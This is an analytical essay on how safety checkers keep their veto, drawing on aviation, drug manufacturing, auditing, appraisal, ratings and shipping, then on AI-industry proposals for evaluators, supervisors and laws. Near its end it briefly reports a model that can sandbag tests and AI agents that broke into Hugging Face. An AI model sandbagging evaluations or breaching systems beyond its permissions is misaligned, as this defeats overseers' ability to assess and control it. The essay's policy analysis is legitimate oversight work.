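| Paul Moore at HBOS | The bank | The chief executive | The bank's executives and board | The chief executive dismissed him |
| Deepwater Horizon's crew | Their employers | Their employers | Nobody, under the stop-work policies | They misread the danger until too late |

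Separate funding for safety staff is the most common recommendation after an accident, but it isn't always necessary. Drug companies pay the people who reject their products, and the veto still works reasonably well. Separate funding seems to matter most where a project can legally go ahead without the safety staff's approval, as at NASA. Even there it isn't enough, since NASA's technical authorities had separate funding and still struggled to get their concerns about Starliner heard.

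Aviation, medicine and banking all involve someone outside management when a checker is appointed or removed, but to different degrees. The FAA approves Boeing's certifiers, drug companies in Europe only have to tell regulators about a replacement, and a bank needs its board's consent to remove its risk chief. These arrangements make it harder to remove a checker quietly, but they give little protection against slow promotion or a poor pay rise, which the expert panel on Boeing thought could be enough to affect someone's judgement.

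The rule about what happens when nobody agrees is at least as important. Boeing's certifiers and Europe's Qualified Persons have to approve work before it can proceed, while Moore and the rig crew had to object to stop it. Required approval puts the burden on the people who want to go ahead. But Thiokol's recommendation was in practice a required approval, and NASA got it by arguing with the company until its managers gave way. A required signature protects much better when the signer is personally accountable for a false one and doesn't also manage the customer relationship. Lund was responsible for both the approval and the customer relationship that night, which is why Mason could ask him to decide as a manager instead of an engineer.

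Access to someone outside the chain of command helps only if that person is willing to act. Congress gave Boeing's certifiers a direct line to the FAA, although the FAA's managers had overruled their own experts. Boisjoly and Thompson had no such route. McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept objecting to NASA officials after his company changed its recommendation, but those officials' superiors never heard his objections.

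### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Drug manufacturing offers the most reassuring precedent, but its quality units rely on agreed tests. A product's specification sets out in advance how much active ingredient a tablet should contain and how much of each impurity is acceptable, and another laboratory can repeat the measurements. If a batch fails, executives have little basis for disputing the result. AI companies have no comparable standard for judging whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic's own tests were inconclusive, so an officer who refused a release on that evidence would be in Boisjoly's position, with a serious concern they couldn't quantify.

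GPT-6 Astra can also deliberately do badly on a test, which a batch of tablets can't. An AI company's safety officer may therefore have to decide how far to trust the test as well as what to conclude from it, and a colleague who wants to release the model can always point to the reassuring result.

Licensing is another large difference. A drug maker needs permission to manufacture and sell, and can lose it. Regulators can therefore insist that every company has a quality unit and can punish those that ignore theirs. Frontier developers in the United States don't need a comparable licence to release a model. A developer can give its safety officer the same powers as a Qualified Person, but it can't make its competitors do the same, and its own board can take those powers away.

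Older industries also know much more about how their products fail than AI companies do. The shuttle programme had a list of more than 5,000 hazards, and aircraft certifiers can draw on a long history of crashes. These lists are far from complete, and a listed hazard can still be played down. NASA's list included debris strikes, yet the agency came to regard foam debris as a maintenance problem. But a checker who can name the part that might break and describe what would happen next is harder to dismiss than one who suspects that a model might do something nobody has seen before.

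The analogy with releasing a batch is also misleading because a new frontier model is closer to a new drug. Each batch is another copy of a product that a government agency has already approved, and a company that rejects one can still sell the others. A new model is a different product with unknown effects, and refusing to release it can cost the company a large part of a year's sales. In medicine, the manufacturer has to persuade the regulator to approve a new drug, rather than leaving the decision to its own quality staff.

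A frontier release has more in common with the Challenger launch, where the engineers had little experience of the conditions and an important customer was waiting. An AI company can test a model many times before releasing it and offer limited access first, which NASA could not do with a crewed launch. But its safety officer would still be judging uncertain evidence without a licensing authority to support a refusal, and insiders in that position have a poor record of stopping anything.

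## What happens when a checker who says no can be replaced?

An outside checker who refuses may lose a client, which is closer to what happened to Anthropic than an insider losing a job for refusing. Pollution auditors, mortgage appraisers, credit rating agencies, company auditors and ship inspectors have all worked for clients who could hire someone more lenient, and many of them yielded to that pressure. Regulators have mainly tried either taking the choice of checker away from the client or making a refusal count against the client wherever it goes next.

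### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and could strike off auditors who filed false readings. But factories and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

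Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In a two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

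Towards the end, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of factories in the old system. The contrast was clearest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors whom the factories had chosen reported 7% of these readings as over the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
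| Soot and dust readings that back-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. The old system had therefore been giving ordinary auditors a reason to lie, and the new one didn't work just by attracting more honest people.

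Factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although those readings appear to be genuine.

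Honest reports reduced pollution most at the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

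The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings as before. They also warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with auditors after more than two years.

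Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now makes the assignments so that neither auditors nor officials can influence them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. India's national government issued rules in August 2025 that provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, but it left the method to later guidelines (*Corporate Affairs Bulletin*, 2025). Taking the choice of auditor away from factories has been slow, even with strong evidence and a willing regulator.

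### Appraisers who wouldn't raise the number

American mortgage lenders put similar pressure on property appraisers before the 2008 financial crisis. A lender normally bases a loan on the lower of the agreed price and the appraiser's valuation. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $250,000 for a house and wants to borrow 80%, or $200,000. If the appraiser values the house at $240,000, an 80% loan comes to only $192,000. The buyer must then find another $8,000, and the sale may collapse. The buyer, the seller and the agents all want a higher valuation. So does a lender that plans to sell the loan, because somebody else will bear the loss if the borrower defaults.

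Appraisers who valued houses lower than lenders wanted lost work. *Two sentences that explain the crisis and how easy it was to avoid* (New Economic Perspectives, 2013) quotes the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which described a petition signed by 11,000 appraisers accusing lenders of "blacklisting honest appraisers". The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, found lenders' blacklists with thousands of names. It also interviewed an appraiser named Tipton, who valued a house at $237,000 when the paperwork suggested $245,000. The lender asked him to reconsider, he refused, and by his account the work stopped.

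Surveys suggest that pressure on appraisers was common. According to RISMedia's *Survey* (2007), 90% of about 1,200 appraisers felt pressure to reach a particular figure, up from 55% in 2003. The Real Deal's *Ken Harney appraiser pressure at pandemic proportions* reported that 68% had lost a client after refusing to inflate a valuation. Appraisers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but that explains the rise since 2003 less easily.

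The reform began with a court case in New York. Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal*, describe how the lender Washington Mutual pressed eAppraiseIT, a company that arranged appraisals, for higher valuations and threatened to end their contract. eAppraiseIT drew up a list of appraisers whom the lender had approved. New York's attorney general sued in November 2007, then turned to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. They agreed to buy only loans that complied with a new Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009.

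The code kept a lender's sales staff out of choosing the appraiser. It also prohibited lenders from withholding or promising future business to influence a valuation (Federal Housing Finance Agency, 2008). The code was a private agreement, and the main federal bank regulators opposed it. But because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for about 69% of new mortgages in 2009, few lenders could ignore their terms. A lender that complied also had less reason to fear losing customers to one that didn't.

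To measure the code's effect, Ding and Nakamura compared homes whose mortgages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy with more expensive homes that the code mostly didn't cover. The code made valuations below the agreed price at least 2.1 percentage points more common, and loan rejections for insufficient collateral 1.2 points more common, than they would otherwise have been. Inflated valuations became less frequent, though valuations remained too high on average. The code covered some of the expensive homes too, so its true effect was probably larger.

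More low valuations don't necessarily mean more accurate ones. House prices were falling, and appraisers had few recent sales to go by. Ding and Nakamura think the code may have worsened the fall by making it harder to get a mortgage. Appraisers with less to fear from saying no may do so more often, including when they shouldn't.

Lenders found another way to put pressure on appraisers. Many complied with the code by hiring management companies to arrange appraisals, and these companies usually paid appraisers less. Stephens (2012) told a House committee that demands for cheaper and faster work had driven many highly qualified appraisers out of the business, and that regulators weren't enforcing the independence rules properly. Congress had written several of the code's terms into law in 2010, but an appraiser could still lose work by being more careful, and therefore slower, than a competitor.

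### Credit ratings under competition

Companies that sell bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely the companies are to repay. A better rating lets them borrow more cheaply. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business for decades, and many policymakers thought that more competition would improve it.

Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested that idea in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than others. Where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

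S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer "investment grade" rating, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew as in others, which suggests that Fitch didn't simply grow where default was harder to predict. Fitch's share also didn't follow booms in borrowing. Becker and Milbourn also predicted each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share alone, so that later events couldn't have influenced the prediction. This is still weaker evidence than Gujarat's, because nobody assigned competition at random. It also concerns corporate bonds. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that agencies' strategies for rating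 governments vary over the economic cycle, so competition may affect government ratings differently.

Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, so they weren't losing these clients outright. One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that an agency protects its reputation for accuracy because it expects to profit from it later, and a strong new rival reduces that profit. Competition can therefore make checkers more lenient even if clients rarely dismiss them.

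A favourable rating from Fitch could also cancel out an unfavourable one. Until July 2005, a leading bond index treated a bond as speculative if either Moody's or S&P did. It then switched to the middle rating of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was speculative, Fitch's rating now decided how the index classified it.

In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, such as bundles of mortgages, instead of letting the companies that issue them choose. The final Dodd-Frank Act only required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea, and the SEC didn't set up such a system. The Act also increased agencies' exposure to lawsuits and regulatory penalties, but *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no evidence that corporate ratings became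 more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, so they seem to have become more concerned with avoiding blame but no better at judging risk.

### Auditors and the clients who leave them

An auditor can express reservations about a company's accounts or warn that the company may not survive the coming year. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after receiving an opinion with reservations. But the companies that switched weren't clearly more likely to get a clean opinion the following year.

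Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, suspected that comparing companies that switch auditors with those that don't was misleading, because companies that switch may be in worse shape to begin with. He estimated which opinion each British company in his sample would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching. Unfavourable opinions would have been more common, so companies did seem to benefit from choosing auditors who were likely to be lenient, in some cases apparently by keeping the one they had.

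American regulators responded mainly by making these changes visible. A listed company must report within four business days that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed. It must disclose any reservations in the auditor's last two annual reports and any serious disagreements over the accounts. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether the company's description is correct, and the company must publish the letter. The company must also disclose whether it asked the new auditor's opinion on a disputed question before hiring the firm.

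These rules warn investors, but the new auditor can still reach a different conclusion from the old one. The rules also can't reveal pressure that succeeded, because an auditor who gives in has no disagreement to report.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports*, found some evidence for this approach. Companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss an auditor who had warned that the company might fail. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it didn't. The European Union requires listed companies to change auditors, usually after ten years. Rotation reduces what an auditor can earn by pleasing one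 client, but as Gujarat's three-year limit shows, a reputation for leniency still brings in work if clients choose the next auditor.

### Ships that take their repairs with them

Shipping has a more direct remedy. Shipowners pay classification societies to inspect their ships' structure and machinery. Without a society's certificate, a ship will have trouble getting insurance or permission to sail. If inspectors find a badly corroded steel plate, the society can impose a "condition of class", which requires the owner to repair it by a certain date. Owners who didn't want to pay for repairs could once move the ship to a more lenient society, a practice known as class hopping.

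The main societies now have a procedure for such transfers, and European Union law has a similar rule. The old society must give the new one the ship's history, including any overdue inspections and repairs. The new society can issue its certificates only after the owner has completed the overdue work as the old society specified. If an owner has until the end of June to replace the plate and changes societies in May, the June deadline still applies. An owner who changes in July without having done the work must replace the plate before getting a new certificate.

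The owner can still leave, perhaps for better service or a lower price, but must still make the repair. The first society may still lose the client, but the refusal is less likely to be the reason, and no competitor can win the business by offering to overlook the repair.

The rule only transfers problems that the first society recorded, and it still depends on the second society's inspectors. The tanker *Erika* moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. It broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts convicted RINA of negligence in certifying the ship, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. The European Union made the transfer rule law after the disaster. European port authorities also publish how often they detain ships from each society, which puts a lax society's reputation at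 risk.

It is hard to tell how well the transfer rule works. Owners change societies for many reasons, including price and the sale of a ship, so a count of transfers can't show how many owners were avoiding repairs or how many the rule discouraged from trying.

### What do the repairs have in common?

A simple calculation helps to compare them. Suppose a checker cares only about money and is deciding whether to approve something unsafe. Write k for the chance that refusing loses the client, F for the value of the client's future business, d for the chance that somebody discovers a false approval, and P for the penalty. Refusing pays when

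d × P > k × F.

Suppose an auditor in Gujarat expects to earn 24,000 rupees a year from a factory for two more years, and is certain to lose the work by reporting the truth. If a false report has a 2% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed 2.4 million rupees to make lying less profitable than honesty. If back-checks raise the chance to 20%, the penalty need only exceed 240,000 rupees. If the factory can't choose its auditor, honesty doesn't put the work at risk, and any penalty will do. The calculation leaves out bribes and conscience, but it shows why large penalties alone are an expensive way to keep a checker honest.

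Random assignment reduces k directly. So does a transfer rule, because the client gains nothing by moving to avoid the refusal. The appraisal code prohibited punishing an appraiser for a low valuation, but that is harder to enforce because a lender can always give another reason for sending the work elsewhere. Disclosure makes leaving more embarrassing, but it doesn't stop the client from getting a more favorable answer from the next auditor. The Dodd-Frank Act mostly raised P for rating agencies, and companies could still choose their agency.

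Each effective repair also depended on someone other than the client or the checker. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could refuse to buy a loan, and insurers could refuse to cover a ship. The client needed their cooperation and couldn't get it just by finding a friendlier checker.

### Why is an AI company harder to protect?

A shipowner who dismisses a classification society still has the ship and still needs a certificate for it. Anthropic, by contrast, both supplied the product and set limits on it. The Defense Department escaped those limits by replacing Claude with another model, and it didn't need anyone's certificate to use the replacement.

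A refusal could therefore still affect the department after it changed suppliers only if the rule also bound the rival suppliers. If Anthropic had turned down a particular surveillance project, a strict version of the rule would have required the companies that later signed contracts with the Pentagon to turn it down too, until someone with the authority to decide had settled the objection. A milder version would copy the rules on auditors and require the department to tell the next supplier what the last one had refused and why, but the next supplier could still take the work.

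The strict version would be much harder to justify than the shipping rule. Classification societies apply broadly similar technical standards, so the second society usually enforces something it would have required anyway. Anthropic, by contrast, set its own limits, which were stricter than the law. If one company's refusal bound the whole industry, its executives could decide what the armed forces were able to buy, and the department's complaint about unelected executives would be very hard to answer. A mistaken refusal would also bind everyone. Suppliers would need to agree on a standard beforehand, and the customer would need some way to appeal.

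An internal veto would be even harder to transfer to another company. A corroded plate is still there after a ship changes classification society, but the fault that made OpenAI cancel GPT-6.1 Astra belonged to that model. Customers who used Claude instead didn't bring the fault with them, so it would have made no sense to block every rival's next model. A concern about a dangerous ability is easier to carry over, because several models may have the same ability. If one developer withholds a model until there are safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking skills, a regulator could require the same safeguards for any model with comparable skills. The regulator would then be setting an industry standard, and the first company's refusal would only have drawn attention to the need for one.

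Taking the choice of supplier away from the customer isn't promising either. AI models differ in quality and price, and nobody would want the Pentagon to receive one at random. Gujarat's method suits the outside evaluators of AI models much better, because a developer that picks and pays its own evaluator can replace a critical one. Pooled funding could remove the threat of replacement.

The Pentagon case also lacked an independent body to enforce a fix. Gujarat's regulator was independent of the factories' owners, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were separate from the lenders pressuring appraisers. The Defense Department was itself the customer that had been refused, and it set the "any lawful use" terms for its other AI suppliers. A rule that applied one supplier's refusal to the next would therefore have to come from Congress or a change in the government's own policy.

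## What could make a safety veto last in the AI industry?

Any such rule would take time to pass. In autumn 2026 the AI companies began by letting in outside assessors, which they could do on their own. Other proposals would give the government a veto, bind rivals to an agreement, or create supervisors who can stop work. Most of the proposals guard against only one or two of the three ways to lose a veto: its holder is removed, the rule is rewritten, or a rival takes the business.

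### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies were improving AI faster than they were learning to control it. He pointed to models' growing role in building their successors and to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, in passages quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

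He proposed three steps, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). First, every frontier developer would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limited the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, perhaps starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

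Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same kind of access to OpenAI. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld new abilities from the public. His version would not address accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

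Governments were less receptive. According to the commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

On September 29, the White House persuaded six companies to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should control its models' dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of directors to oversee the arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

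A committee of directors could hold an internal veto, but its only role under the accord is to oversee the controls and receive reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

### What can an embedded evaluator do?

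In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

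Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, which are among the most likely reasons to block a release. Yet SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

In November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment. METR will concentrate on a single large training run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

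OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk freely only to employees the company has approved. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to other people, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a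 large part of the evaluators' job in Amodei's essay.

A company that dislikes an assessor's findings can let a short agreement end and choose another assessor next time, without dismissing anyone. Money adds to the pressure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators need independence and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and admitted when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. METR is probably less exposed, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could survive losing access to one developer.

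None of these evaluators can block a release, but they could help a body that can. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee received the assessors' unredacted findings before each launch, it could compare them with the engineers' account. It is unclear whether the committee will receive them, but Transluce and OpenAI intend a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions.

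### A supervisor who could stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs the powers of a bank supervisor. They propose that each frontier developer host an independent team, paid from a pooled fund so that no company pays its own evaluators. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step.

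The top rung of this ladder is a power to stop training runs above a set amount of computing, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of AI agents outside an isolated environment. The person holding that power wouldn't report to the chief executive, and the company couldn't dismiss them. An emergency stop would be short unless the outside body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to publish their name and reasons.

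This plan offers better protection against removal than any arrangement now in place at an AI company, but the outside body needs more thought. The draft terms limit each contributor to 20% of the body's funding, so it would need at least five contributors. If it had exactly five and one left, the others would exceed the limit. The body would also be confined to judging companies' public answers about who controls their systems, and wouldn't evaluate models. But it could hardly decide whether to extend a stop without judging technical evidence about the model.

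A developer facing a stop on years of work could also withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that, for this reason, a contract "binds least when it matters most". They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to do business only with developers that accept supervision.

One precedent for AI companies supervising each other is the New York clearing house, through which banks did so before the United States had a central bank. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed an examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed one another to settle payments. An AI company that left a supervision scheme would lose nothing comparable unless its suppliers or customers cared whether it was a member.

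A supervisor may also hesitate to use its strongest power. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures, but it never used its most drastic power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention this case. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they have a commercial interest in companies adopting part of the plan.

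### Agreements that wait for rivals to sign

A company with a permanent supervisor would still lose business to rivals without one. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, much as a treaty takes effect once enough countries ratify it. The first company to sign would give up very little, because it would have no duty to stop until enough others joined. The only such protection in Anthropic's old promise to pause was an escape clause.

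Choosing how many signatures an agreement should require is hard. Suppose each of six frontier developers has an 80% chance of signing, regardless of what the others do. An agreement that needs all six has a 26% chance of taking effect (0.8⁶). If five are enough, the chance is 66%, and if four are enough, it is 90%.

But an agreement among four of the six companies leaves out two, which may well be the least careful. A company could also gain customers by staying out after the others sign. Requiring all six to sign would remove that temptation, but it would also let any one company block the agreement. The example treats the companies' decisions as independent, though in practice an early signature from a leading company might persuade others to follow.

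Companies would also need to know whether their rivals were complying. Training runs aren't public the way product launches are, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a pause can fail if rivals learn about it too slowly. Amodei expects embedded evaluators to help with this. METR may have enough access at Anthropic to confirm that a training run has stopped without revealing anything valuable about the model. OpenAI's assessors would find this much harder, because someone assigned to one training run can't easily rule out another.

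Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay releases looks a lot like an agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could make an exception.

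Companies face much less legal risk when they share test methods or warn each other about a dangerous ability than when they agree on a release date, because each remains free to choose its own date. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

Informal government support wouldn't be enough to protect companies from antitrust liability if they agreed to a pause. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't escape liability for fixing prices by showing that officials had tacitly approved. The White House accord calls for its signatories to meet regularly and develop industry standards, but it doesn't authorize them to agree on a pause.

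Companies have little official guidance on how antitrust law applies to collaboration between competitors, because the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but the answer doesn't bind the courts or prevent private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers firmer protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Using it would require the cooperation of an administration whose president has rejected a slowdown.

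### What does the law require before a release?

A law can bind companies that would never sign an agreement, and it avoids the antitrust problem. Existing laws mostly require companies to explain their decisions, and only the European Union gives an outsider much power to reverse those decisions.

| Measure | Who has to follow it | Can an outsider block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Every large frontier developer under California's jurisdiction | No |
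| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Every large frontier developer operating in New York | No |
| EU AI Act | Every company offering the most capable general models in the EU | The European Commission can have it taken off the EU market |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | It adds no outside veto to the act |
| US pre-release review, August 2026 | Companies that volunteer | No |
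| Amodei's proposal, not yet law | Every frontier developer in the United States | Yes, the government |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they review risks when deciding on a release. It doesn't set a level of risk at which they must block a release. The law also lets a company loosen its framework, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 1% of what Anthropic's Pentagon contract could have paid in an average year.

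California's whistleblower protection does more for someone who holds a veto. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't retaliate against them for warning the authorities, or a manager with power over them, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

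A safety officer who puts a serious objection in writing therefore has more legal protection than one who quietly declines to sign. But the law leaves the release decision with the company, so executives can keep the officer and release the model anyway.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

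Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promised to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves but must report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. They also promised not to retaliate against staff who give that office information about these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

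Meta still has to follow the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and, if the company doesn't comply, to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to every competitor in a large market. But the act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a launch, and a company could continue selling the same model outside Europe.

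The US federal government has relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a broader framework that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. Under this framework, companies may submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. A company that waits for the results can fall up to a month behind a rival that skips the review.

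Prosecutors and courts can also act, usually after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A large judgment would give OpenAI's executives a stronger reason to listen to their safety committee, but it could take years.

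### Should the government hold a veto?

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that a qualified outside organisation test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. If they revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model. He compared this to how the FAA regulates aircraft. The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Private firms would face the same temptation as credit rating agencies if developers could choose between them.

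In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a more ambitious law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could also block training and internal use, which would let them act on dangers that arise before a release. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. An agency would decide which levels of ability require stronger protections, and Amodei suggested no figures for those levels.

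Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and it now keeps each newly trained frontier model out of research on later models for 14 days. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But he presented these steps as experiments, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

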